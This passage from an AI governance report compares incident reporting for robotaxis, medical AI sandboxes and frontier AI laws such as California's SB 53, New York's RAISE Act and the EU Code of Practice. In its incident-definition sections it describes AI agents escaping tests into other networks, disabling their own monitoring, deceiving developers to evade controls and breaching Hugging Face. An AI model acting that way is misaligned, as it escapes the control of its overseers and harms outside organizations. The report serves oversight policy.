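| NHTSA | September 2024 | Penalty of $1.5 million and at least two years of extra reporting |
| US Justice Department | November 2024 | Criminal fine of $500,000 under a deferred prosecution agreement |

Cruise's fines came to about $2.1 million, a trivial sum for a business on which General Motors had spent more than $10 billion. Losing its permits mattered far more. Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide, its chief executive resigned, and it laid off about a quarter of its staff. General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi work in December 2024, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand the business. For regulators who want honest reports from AI developers, the power to stop a product from operating probably matters more than the size of fines.

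Quinn Emanuel blamed Cruise's poor leadership, mistakes of judgment and "us versus them" attitude towards officials. It didn't conclude that staff had set out to deceive regulators, but Cruise admitted in its settlement with the Justice Department that it had filed a false report to influence a federal investigation.

Cruise fixed the fault in November 2023 by recalling 950 cars and changing their software so that they would stay where they were after this kind of collision. But regulators had lost time they could have used to ask whether other driverless cars would also try to pull over with someone trapped underneath. The one-day deadline then in force hadn't helped, because Cruise's staff already had the facts and left them out.

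### Waymo's recalls

Crash reports worked much more as intended in a case involving Waymo. In May 2024, NHTSA opened an investigation into 22 incidents, 17 of them crashes (*Unexpected ADS behavior*, 2024). Some Waymo cars had driven into gates and chains. Waymo had reported crashes under the order, and the agency had found other incidents, such as cars driving in the wrong lane, in public sources.

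During the investigation, Waymo told NHTSA about nine more collisions with gates, chains and similar barriers. Waymo released new software in November 2024 and had installed it on every car by late December. In May 2025, it filed a recall covering 1,212 vehicles. A software recall can simply be a formal record of a defect and its repair, and no car had to go back to a workshop for this one.

It is hard to tell how much the regulator contributed. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) states that the company had already identified the problem and was working on updates when the investigation began. The investigation may have made Waymo finish sooner, or it may only have publicly documented a repair that was coming anyway. The public record has some value either way, because other companies can use it to check whether their cars also fail to detect a chain across a driveway.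 Waymo reported that the update "significantly reduced" the likelihood of such collisions, but gave no figures.

A more dangerous fault didn't show up in the crash reports. In September 2025, a Waymo car slowed for a school bus and then drove on while the bus's stop arm was still out. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traced the behavior to an August software release that changed how the system predicted other road users' movements. The system sometimes wrongly determined that the car was blocking the bus, and the car moved off to get out of the way.

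The cars hit nobody, so the order didn't require a report. Waymo's own monitoring detected the September event, but NHTSA began its investigation in October because of a news report, according to WBHM's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses*. An Atlanta television station had shown a Waymo car driving around a stopped school bus. Because Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, NHTSA (2025) thought similar incidents had very likely happened before.

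Waymo installed a fix on all affected cars by November 17 and filed a recall in December covering 3,067 vehicles. It said the fix was sufficient and refused a request from Texas authorities to suspend service in school districts, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). More incidents occurred in Austin in January 2026, and the NTSB, which investigates transport accidents, began looking into them. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the fix had worked. Most of the incidents it identified took place after the repair, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

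The fix may still have helped. The faulty software was in wide use for only about two months, so there was much more time for incidents after the repair than before it, and by then officials and schools were also looking for them. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) includes a statement from Waymo that it has had no citations since March 2026. But if the repair had dealt with every cause, there should have been almost no incidents afterwards. In 2024, NHTSA had also asked whether a fix to Tesla's Autopilot had worked, when crashes continued after a recall of about two million cars.

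Waymo's problem with closed roads also recurred. In June 2026 it recalled 3,871 vehicles because they could enter freeway construction zones and drive through them at speed, according to NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026) and Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). In November it recalled its whole driverless fleet, by then 4,488 vehicles. Rivers (2026) reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that cars had entered closed freeway lanes and failed to stay stopped when police signaled by hand. Days earlier, California's DMV had barred the company from the state's freeways, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*.

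In these cases, a regulator and a company exchanged information quickly, and the company changed its software within weeks. But a regulator that stopped investigating once the company reported a repair would have wrongly counted the school bus recall as a success.

NHTSA has also started to look for problems that several companies share. In July 2026 its head told self-driving companies to address a "clear pattern" of interference with emergency vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026). On the same day, Amazon's robotaxi company, Zoox, filed its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), recalling 105 vehicles that might not respond to heavy smoke at emergency scenes. The timing suggests Zoox was already working on the problem.

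Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reported that the US government was also developing rules on how automated vehicles must behave, in response to such mishaps. For one planned rule, listed by the White House budget office (OMB), NHTSA would first ask the public how to assess automated driving. The agency eventually wants repeatable tests of particular skills. If it bases those tests on past incidents, a company entering the market could learn from other companies' crashes.

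### How a regulatory sandbox works

Crash reports arrive after something has gone wrong. In a regulatory sandbox, the regulator and the developer try to find problems earlier. The details vary, but a typical trial has five stages:

1. The developer applies. It describes its product and a question it can't settle alone, such as what evidence would show that the product is safe. The regulator usually prefers questions that are new to it as well.
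2. The two sides agree on a plan that covers the tests, the data, the safeguards, the length of the trial and the conditions for stopping it.
3. The developer runs the tests, perhaps on old records or in a simulation first and then with a limited number of real users.
4. The regulator follows the results and gives guidance. It can ask for changes or end the trial if the risk is too high.
5. An exit report records what the two sides did and learned. The developer can use it when applying for approval, and the regulator can publish the parts that would help others.

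A developer can leave a sandbox without gaining approval, and may well learn that its product needs another year of testing.

### The AI Airlock in the United Kingdom

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices in the UK, launched a sandbox for medical AI called the AI Airlock in 2024. That December it announced five products for the pilot:

| Product | What it does | A safety question it raises |
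|---|---|---|
| Lenus Stratify | Predicts severe outcomes in patients with a chronic lung disease | Can doctors understand a risk score well enough to question it? |
| Philips' radiology tool | Drafts the summary of a radiology report | Does the summary invent or omit a finding? |
| SmartGuideline | Answers clinicians' questions from national guidelines | How often does it make up an answer? |
| OncoFlow | Helps prepare care plans for cancer patients | How can anyone check a plan tailored to one patient? |
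| FAMOS, from Newton's Tree | Monitors other AI tools in hospitals | Who has to act when a tool gets worse? |

The last question is hard to answer. If a hospital buys a program that finds tumors on scans and later replaces its scanner, the new images might look slightly different, causing the program to miss more tumors. The developer can't see the hospital's patients, the hospital may not have the staff to check the program's accuracy, and the regulator approved the program based on the old images. A monitoring tool could detect the change, but somebody has to decide how large a drop in accuracy is unacceptable and who must switch the program off.

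The MHRA's publications on the pilot focused on output that the AI had made up, explaining results to clinicians, and monitoring products after release. They covered the evidence and guidance such products need, and did not certify any of the five as safe. The agency then ran a second round with seven more technologies, including tools that write clinical notes. It planned to use the findings to inform the National Commission on the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, which it set up in 2025 to advise on new rules.

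The MHRA changed its own program and its plans for advice, a modest change in practice. The pilot was far too small to show an effect on patients. Its main value will depend on whether guidance for all developers includes what the MHRA learned from the few in the pilot.

### An attempt to certify companies in the United States

In 2017, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) set out to test whether it could assess a medical software company once and then review its products more lightly. The FDA normally reviews each medical device, and a significant change can require another review, which is awkward for software that a company updates every few weeks.

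More than 100 companies expressed interest in the software precertification pilot, and the FDA chose nine: Apple, Fitbit, Johnson & Johnson, Pear Therapeutics, Phosphorus, Roche, Samsung, Tidepool and Verily. Under the proposed system, the FDA would appraise how well a company developed and tested software, decide whether the product was risky enough to need a review before sale, carry out a shorter review if it was, and use data from real patients to check that the product kept working.

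Officials visited the companies and practiced appraising them, looking for evidence of five qualities: patient safety, product quality, clinical responsibility, cybersecurity and a proactive culture. Well-run companies could show these in different ways. A large manufacturer may have a department and a written procedure for every kind of complaint, while the engineers in a small firm may read all the complaints themselves. The small firm would fail a checklist based on the large manufacturer, but without a checklist, two officials might judge the same company differently.

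The FDA also compared the pilot with its normal review. Pear's program for treating chronic insomnia, for example, went through both at the same time before it was cleared in 2020. This was a sensible way to experiment because patients still had the protection of the full review.

US law was an obstacle because it generally makes a device's approval depend on evidence about the device itself. The FDA tried to work within De Novo, a route for new kinds of low- and moderate-risk devices. A successful De Novo application creates a new category, and later companies can get a similar product cleared by comparing it with the first. The FDA couldn't restrict such a category to companies it had appraised, so a company it hadn't appraised could have benefited from a lighter review designed for companies with proven methods.

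In its final report in September 2022, the FDA concluded that it couldn't put precertification into practice under its existing powers and that a new system would need legislation. Three Democratic senators, Elizabeth Warren, Patty Murray and Tina Smith, had questioned its legal authority as early as 2018. Congress didn't authorize precertification, but in December 2022 it gave the FDA explicit power to approve a plan for future changes along with a device, so that the company can make those changes without a new application. This solves part of the same problem while keeping the review focused on the product.

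The pilot is relevant to frontier AI because a safety framework also describes a company's methods, and regulators may be tempted to trust a developer whose framework is good, even though its methods can deteriorate. Pear filed for bankruptcy in April 2023, seven months after the FDA's report. A regulator that had relied on its appraisal of Pear's staff and culture would have had to repeat the appraisal for whoever bought Pear's products.

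### Sandboxes under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires every member state to run at least one AI sandbox, alone or jointly with other countries. The original deadline was August 2, 2026, but an amendment that year postponed it to August 2, 2027. Small companies can usually take part for free.

If a participating developer keeps to the agreed plan and follows the authority's guidance in good faith, authorities in the EU can't fine it for breaking the Act. The developer must still compensate anyone it harms, and the authority can suspend the trial if it finds a serious risk that the developer can't reduce. US aviation also offers pilots protection, but for reporting a mistake rather than for following guidance.

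By law, authorities and the bodies that certify products must consider the exit report favorably, which should speed up approval. The report becomes public only if both the developer and the authority agree. A developer whose trial went badly can therefore keep other companies from learning about it by refusing consent, although the European Commission and the board of national authorities can still read the report.

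The Act needs this kind of trial because nobody yet knows what some of its requirements mean in practice. Lewis and colleagues argue that the Act should at first serve as a framework for regulatory learning, in which authorities, companies and the people affected work out suitable measures and then revise them. European product law has long dealt with physical safety. The Act extends it to fundamental rights such as non-discrimination and freedom of expression, and there is little experience of testing products for their effects on these rights. *ADAPT Centre Contribution on Implementation of the EU AI Act* (Lewis, Lasek-Markey and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of public bodies that must assess how a high-risk system would affect people's rights before using it, when it was still undefined what form of assessment would be acceptable.

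They sort such uncertainties by the right at stake, the type of AI system and the relationship between the organizations involved. An answer for one combination may not apply to another. For instance, a sandbox could establish how to test a company's recruitment software for discrimination without settling who is responsible when a public agency buys the same software and changes its settings.

Authorities also have to share lessons with each other. Lewis and colleagues counted ten Irish agencies and departments that enforce the existing product laws covered by the Act, and nine Irish bodies that protect fundamental rights. A lesson about medical software, for example, may be useful to the agency responsible for machinery.

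Evidence from early national sandboxes is encouraging but thin. Spain started its sandbox before the Act required one, chose 12 high-risk systems in 2025 and later published practical guides based partly on the trial, which at least shared knowledge beyond the participants. Norway, which is outside the EU but applies EU data protection law, has run a privacy sandbox for AI since 2020. One participant, the national welfare agency, wanted to predict who would stay on sick leave for a long time, so that its staff could avoid unnecessary meetings. The data protection authority concluded that the agency could probably use such a tool, but that the law did not clearly allow it to train the tool on people's records. The agency learned this before it had put the tool into use, and lawmakers learned of a gap in the law that they could fix.

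### Volunteers and friendly supervisors

Companies choose whether to apply to a sandbox, and regulators choose among the applicants. Both choices favor organized companies with little to hide, so if participants later have fewer accidents than other companies, the sandbox may not be the reason. The best-known statistical evidence on sandboxes measures fundraising rather than customer safety. *Inside the Regulatory Sandbox* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2020) found that financial technology firms in a UK sandbox raised about 15% more capital after entering it.

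Volunteers can reveal unclear rules even if they aren't representative of the industry. If a careful company can't work out how to comply with a requirement, less careful ones probably can't either, and the regulator can rewrite it for everyone. Volunteers are much less likely to reveal hidden dangers, since the developers most likely to conceal a problem won't apply. Regulators need mandatory reports and inspections to find those. When a sandbox has more suitable applicants than places, the regulator could also choose among them by lottery and compare the companies it admits with those it turns away, as the researchers did with factories in Gujarat.

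Officials who have advised a company for a year may also find it hard to criticize the result. They may have come to like the people involved, and a failure would reflect badly on their own advice. The FAA supervisor who let Southwest keep flying uninspected aircraft had this kind of close relationship with the airline. The risk is greater in the EU because a company that has followed bad guidance in good faith can't be fined for the consequences.

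Keeping companies at a distance also has drawbacks. Cruise's relations with officials were hostile, and the officials didn't get the facts. Waymo and NHTSA talked for months about gates and chains, yet the agency later reopened the question of whether the company's school bus repair had worked. Contact evidently doesn't have to lead to leniency, at least when the regulator keeps its own sources of information. A sandbox authority could also guard against leniency by giving enforcement to different staff, publishing exit reports by default and checking on the product after the trial ends.

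## What laws, codes and company policies require to be shared

Car and medical regulators wrote their own rules and companies responded, but the main safety rule for frontier models began with the companies. They wrote safety frameworks for themselves, and governments later made these a legal duty. Governments also began to require incident reports, though most of these duties apply only after serious harm.

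### How the safety framework became law

Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It sorted models into levels by how dangerous their abilities were and listed the safeguards each level needed. Anthropic loosely modeled the levels on the US government's biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. OpenAI published a framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind published one in May 2024.

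Later that May, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised governments that they would publish such frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The commitments copied the central idea of deciding in advance how much danger is too much and holding back a model if safeguards can't keep the danger below that limit. They added a deadline and an expectation that companies would consider their home governments' views when setting the limit. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft published their first frameworks around the deadline. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, later counted 12 companies that had published one. Several companies that had made the promise weren't on its list, and no government could penalize them.

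The EU went further with its Code of Practice of July 2025, which describes how developers of general-purpose models can comply with the EU AI Act. Signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI signed the safety chapter, but Meta refused. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) explains that a company that does not sign must show in some other way that it complies with the Act, and may face more requests for information.

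The Code kept the framework and added outside checks. Signatories give the European Commission's AI Office their full framework and a report on the risks of each new model. Independent evaluators also test new models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough. The Code recommends allowing at least 20 business days for this testing. xAI missed its own May 2025 deadline for a final framework and published one that August, a few weeks after signing the Code. Signing may have sped up publication, though the timing alone can't prove that.

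California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, requires large developers to have a framework. The legislature's findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), describe frameworks as an "industry best practice" that not all developers followed consistently. The law lists ten topics that a framework must cover, including how the developer measures dangerous abilities, protects its models from theft and manages the risks of using them internally. It lets the developer decide what level of risk is acceptable.

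SB 53 mainly adds a legal duty for developers to follow their own frameworks. A large developer that breaks its framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation. If it materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter California bill, SB 1047, in 2024. According to the law firm ZwillGen, SB 53 left out that bill's yearly outside audits, 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and requirement that developers be able to shut a model down completely.

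Legally requiring companies to keep their own safety commitments gives them a reason to make those commitments vague. A developer that promises four weeks of testing for biological risks before each release breaks the law if it stops after three, but a violation is much harder to identify if the developer promised only "appropriate" testing. New York's lawmakers seem to have noticed this problem. According to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), their law requires developers to describe their measures in "detail" and explain how they will handle risks, while California's law requires them to explain only how they approach risks.

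In most other ways, amendments that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in March 2026 brought New York's law closer to California's, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). New York also gave its financial regulator, the Department of Financial Services, broad power to write further rules, so the department can respond without new legislation if frameworks prove too vague.

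Illinois followed in July 2026. The ten topics in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* match California's almost word for word, but the Act also requires a yearly audit by an independent third party. Lawyers disagree about the combined effect of the three laws. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, describe a growing patchwork of state rules, while Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a de facto national standard. For frameworks, the near-identical wording supports Davis Wright Tremaine's view.

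It is too early to know how developers will respond to the New York and Illinois laws, which take effect on January 1, 2027. Illinois's framework and audit duties start a year later. Developers' response to California's law, SB 53, was mixed. In December 2025, Anthropic published a separate compliance framework for SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. Two months later, it rewrote the voluntary policy and dropped its promise to stop training more capable models if its safeguards weren't ready. Since April 2025, OpenAI's framework has allowed it to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

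Governments have learned from developers how to write a framework, and companies that had none have published one. This meets the tests of transfer and change of practice, but no one has yet shown that models became safer as a result. The recent changes also suggest that companies may meet the legal minimum while loosening promises that go beyond it.

### The "trust but verify" approach

Supporters of SB 53 call its approach "trust but verify". *Trust but Verify*, the report on carrying out the law, warns that governments may lock in rules that don't work if they act before they understand a risk, but that the harm may come first if they wait. The law therefore relies on developers to design safety practices and supply the evidence governments lack, which public bodies then check. By January 1, 2027, and every year after, California's Department of Technology must also recommend whether to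 update the law's definitions.

So far, SB 53 relies more on trust than on verification. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance and that enforcement will depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the suspicions of the state's Attorney General. The group campaigns for stricter AI rules, but its description fits the text of the law, which requires neither inspections nor audits.

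Whistleblowers may still be a useful check, because they can know about problems the company doesn't want to report. SB 53 protects California staff who work on risk if they tell the Attorney General or federal authorities about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Other California employees are protected if they report a violation of the law. Large developers must also let risk staff raise concerns anonymously inside the company and give them monthly updates on its response. If managers skipped a test that the framework promised, for example, an engineer could report it without proving that anyone was in danger. New York's final law has no such protection, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

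Illinois will add regular audits from 2028. The auditor gets access to unredacted documents, checks whether the developer followed its framework and assesses its internal controls. Neither side may have a financial stake in the other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

These rules remove some of the conflicts of interest that spoiled pollution audits in Gujarat, but the developer still chooses and pays its auditor, and nobody has to repeat a sample of the auditor's checks. The law also lets the developer redact the copy it sends to the state, for example to protect trade secrets or security. Because the audit checks compliance, a developer could pass by keeping every promise in a weak framework.

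### Who must report which incidents

The three state laws use nearly the same definition of a reportable incident. The EU's is broader:

| Law | Who must report | What counts | Deadline | Who sees the report | What other developers learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | Death or injury from loss of control or from stolen or altered models; harm from a catastrophic risk; some cases of a model deceiving its developer | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life or of serious injury | Office of Emergency Services, which may pass it to other parts of government | Anonymized yearly summary from 2027 |
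| New York, RAISE Act | Much as in California | Much as in California | 72 hours after the developer reasonably believes an incident occurred; 24 hours for imminent danger | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Anonymized yearly summary from 2028 |
| Illinois, AI Safety Measures Act | Same as California | Same as California | 72 hours after the developer has grounds for a reasonable belief; 24 hours for imminent danger | Emergency management agency and Attorney General | Anonymized yearly summary by 2029 |
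| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, in general those trained with at least 10²⁵ operations | Death; serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; under the Code, serious cybersecurity breaches | Act: "without undue delay"; Code: 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | No routine sharing |

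The 24-hour reports in the three states go to whichever authority can deal with the danger, such as the police, and not necessarily to the office that collects the other reports.

The state laws define "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The harm must come from the model helping with certain weapons, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

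Suppose an AI agent breaks out of a test, enters another company's network and copies its customer records. Cleaning up costs the victim $5 million. California would probably not require the developer to report this, because nobody was hurt and the damage is far too small to count as a catastrophe. The developer would have to report it only if the agent had also deceived the developer to get around its controls, in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk. In Europe, the same event could count as a serious cybersecurity breach or serious harm to property.

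The EU Code and the state laws also differ on model theft. The Code gives a developer five days to report the theft of a frontier model. Under the state laws, the theft becomes a critical safety incident only once it leads to death, injury or catastrophic harm. By then, the authorities have missed the period when a warning would have been most useful.

The deadlines also start at different moments. Suppose engineers have good grounds on March 3 to believe that a model's loss of control injured someone, and confirm it on March 20. In Illinois, the report would be due by March 6. In California, the company could argue that it discovered the incident only on March 20 and had until April 4. New York and Illinois are stricter because a company can't postpone the deadline by investigating slowly. Their regulators also get rougher information, so follow-up matters more. PolicyRisk's *New York S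 8828* describes how New York's office can make rules requiring further reports after an incident, while California and Illinois merely allow a company to amend its report.

The EU asks for much more detail than the states do. Signatories to the Code update the AI Office at least every four weeks while an incident is unresolved and send a final report within 60 days of resolving it. That report has to explain the root cause, the chain of events and what the company did or recommends doing in response. A state report can consist of a date, a reason why the event qualifies and a "short and plain statement". A regulator could use the EU's final report to work out whether other developers have the same problem, but it will often learn only whom to contact from a state report.

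Penalties differ even more. California's maximum fine of $1 million is 0.005% of annual revenue for a developer with revenue of $20 billion. The EU can fine the same developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover, or $600 million, and can also restrict a model or remove it from the market. After Cruise's crash in San Francisco, losing its permits hurt the company far more than its fines did, but SB 53 gives California no similar power over frontier models.

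An honest report can also lead California's Attorney General to seek a penalty if it shows that the developer skipped a step in its framework. State law protects good-faith statements about risk that were reasonable at the time and keeps incident reports out of public records, but it doesn't guarantee lower penalties for companies that report their own violations.

### The October 2026 guidance

Federal guidance covers many events that the state laws miss, but it is voluntary. On October 16, 2026, CAISSI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published ten practices for companies that train or test AI agents.

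NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) defines a control incident as one in which an agent, without being instructed to, takes significant actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security. The rules it breaks can be explicit or implied. The incident can happen during development, testing or use, and it counts even if no outsider is affected. The escaped agent in the earlier example would clearly qualify. An agent that switched off its own monitoring inside a developer's offices would also qualify if the effect was significant.

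A near miss is an event that carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming a control incident but didn't become one. For example, an agent might find a working password for a system it shouldn't enter and try to log in, but fail because the system is down. According to the guidance, near misses can reveal weaknesses in controls. Aviation collects them for the same reason.

Under the guidance, an agent's actions don't count as a control incident if they follow an attacker's instructions, such as commands a criminal has hidden on a web page. An attack using the flaws that government testers found in ChatGPT Agent in 2025 would therefore be a cybersecurity incident. The distinction makes sense for researchers who want to know why models misbehave on their own. But engineers may not know at first whether an agent was hijacked, so a company that classifies an incident too early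 could send the report to the wrong place.

The ten practices cover how developers prepare for, detect, respond to, recover from and report incidents. The technical ones mainly limit what agents can reach and help staff notice and stop unwanted actions. For learning, the most important practice is probably collecting, retaining and analyzing evidence of what happened. Without records of what an agent saw and did, an investigator may be unable to tell a misunderstood instruction from an attempt to get around a restriction, and those problems need different fixes.

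Under three of the practices, developers should coordinate with the people and companies affected, notify the government and share information publicly. A public account could help competitors check their own systems, which the state laws do poorly. Developers should also give outsiders a way to report incidents to them, which would help when a victim is the first to notice a problem.

The guidance asks developers to set their own criteria for how severe an incident is and leaves a common scale for future work. So two companies could score the same event differently, or one could notify the government when the other didn't. Officials would then have trouble comparing the companies' reports, as with car crashes.

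A state could give such guidance legal force. SB 53 lets California designate a federal document as an alternative to its own reporting rule if the document is meant to deal with catastrophic risk and its standards are at least roughly as strict. A developer that chose to comply through the document would break state law if it didn't follow it. Illinois has a similar provision. The states would decide whether the October guidance qualifies, and no developer would have to choose it.

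### The White House accord and earlier promises

The federal government has also relied on promises by company leaders. On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to adopt strong internal controls, have an independent auditor assess them, and set up a board committee to review the auditor's reports. Some companies were already doing parts of this.

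Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, found no announced way to enforce it. The accord says it "may make sense to codify these steps" in law over time. Roughly the same thing happened with safety frameworks. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, questioned relying so heavily on companies to police themselves.

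The accord originally had no deadlines. On December 3, after a meeting with the companies, the White House published some:

- By December 31, 2026, each company will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for technical controls.
- By January 31, 2027, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls.
- By the same date, each will "aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review whether it is keeping to the accord.

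The dates make a broken promise easier to notice, but they don't make the promises enforceable. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The commitments in the White House statement, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, also don't require a company to publish its audit or give it to the government, so a serious finding might reach only the company's board. Illinois's audits will at least produce a public report, even if it is redacted.

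The White House has taken a firmer tone on incidents. In October its new task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told companies to report rogue behavior by their products and correct it immediately, according to Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*. Its leaders warned that they would not tolerate "delayed notification", but the warning came without new rules, so developers couldn't look up what counted as delayed. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that Emil Michael, a vice chair of the task force, will build a system for companies to alert the government early to breaches, hacks and other problems.

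*White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force adopted its charter on October 15 and has 120 days, until about February 12, 2027, to work out how the government should handle AI. The task force also commissioned the President's science advisers to write a report on AI risk, covering control of models and accountability for them. Any reporting system the task force designs could still be voluntary.

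In July 2023 seven companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, made voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. Eight more joined that September, and Apple joined in 2024, bringing the total to 16. Akin Gump's *White House Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional AI Companies* (2023) lists sharing information about risks and vulnerabilities among the commitments.

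Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed about keeping eight commitments, including information sharing. OpenAI had the highest overall score, 83%, and the average was 53%. The average was lowest for protecting models from theft, at 17%, with 11 companies scoring zero.

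A low score could mean that a company broke its promise or that it kept the promise without telling the public. This ambiguity matters especially for information sharing, because companies often have good reason to warn each other about flaws privately. The Frontier Model Forum started within days of the July 2023 commitments, but its members reached an information-sharing agreement only about 20 months later. Outsiders can see that the agreement exists, but it is much harder for them to establish what members share under it and whether that has led anyone to fix anything.

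Wang and colleagues recommend that companies disclose how they meet their commitments in a form others can verify. The 2026 accord moves toward this by requiring auditors, but it gives the public no right to see the auditors' findings.

### What the rules leave out

*Models used only inside the company.* SB 53 requires a public report when a developer deploys a new model, and defines deployment as making the model available to a third party. A developer could therefore use a powerful model for six months to write its own software and run its own experiments without publishing a report. Its framework must still cover internal use, and the state would receive confidential summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from that use, normally every three months. But the developer writes the summaries, can propose a different schedule and doesn't have to include the evidence behind them.

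The state laws cover incidents during internal use if they are serious enough. The EU's rules are less clear. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Its preamble also suggests that a developer's own model can fall outside the rules if the company uses it for purely internal work that isn't essential to a product and doesn't affect people's rights. A model that helps build its successor might fit that description, though lawyers could dispute whether such work is essential to a later product.

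None of the four laws requires developers to report near misses. According to Route Fifty, a version of New York's bill that the legislature passed would have made companies report threats they believed were imminent. That would have covered some near misses. The laws' thresholds are so high that most of the events other developers could learn from will fall below them. But if the thresholds were lowered, a small state office couldn't read all the reports, because an agent may try a forbidden action and be blocked thousands of times a day. A workable rule would have to single out the events in which luck, rather than a safeguard, prevented harm.

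After an air crash in the United States, investigators who work for neither the airline nor the regulator look for the cause, whereas AI developers investigate their own incidents. The state laws require officials to review the reports they receive, but not to examine the company's records. The EU requires developers to report a root cause, but they determine it themselves. A developer may honestly blame a badly configured test when the model's training was also at fault, because its engineers know how to fix the test. It may also prefer the explanation that costs less to act on.

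California's first anonymized, aggregated summary of incidents is due to the legislature and the governor on January 1, 2027. It must leave out trade secrets and anything that would endanger security. There are so few frontier developers that these limits could remove most of the useful detail. If only two companies report incidents in a year, almost any technical description would identify one of them to the other. The summary may therefore contain little more than a count of incidents, which engineers can't use to fix anything.

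The law also lets California pass reports to the federal government, the legislature, the governor and state agencies, but not to other developers. A state official who learned that one company's agents had escaped through a flaw in widely used software would have no specific legal route for warning other companies quickly, although the federal government might warn them. The law has nothing like NASA's aviation alerts, so the value of what a company gets back from reporting (B in the reporting model) would be low.

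Only a select group of companies would know the details of the White House's unpublished testing framework, according to Forlini (2026) in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. Other developers therefore couldn't adopt the practices it describes.

### GovAI's recommendations

GovAI, a research organization that studies AI governance, addressed most of these gaps in September 2026. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief by Zaheed Kara, cites the breach of the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, which California officials said fell below the state's reporting threshold. The brief recommends that governments:

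1. extend mandatory reporting to near misses;
2. cover incidents that models cause during training, testing and internal use;
3. require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses;
4. require more reliable ways to trace an agent's actions to whoever is responsible for it;
5. specify which data developers must preserve;
6. encourage early and candid reports by trying out safe harbors;
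7. require developers to plan repairs, check that they carry them out, and make sure that lessons reach the rest of the industry.

The last recommendation comes closest to meeting the three tests of learning, because it covers how a report leads to a repair and then reaches other companies. It also depends on several of the other recommendations, because an investigator can't find the cause if the developer has deleted the records, and a victim can't report an attack to the right developer if nobody knows whose agent carried it out. The October guidance, published four weeks later, covered near misses, training and evidence, but only as advice.

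The safe harbor is the most debatable item. The most serious objection is that it could forgive companies for dangerous conduct in exchange for information the government would soon have had anyway. A company that knows its victim is about to go public could report a day earlier and claim protection. Companies might also take less care if they know that confessing promptly will reduce the consequences. Guerrero and Innes's comparison of state pollution laws supports this worry, at least for broad immunity.

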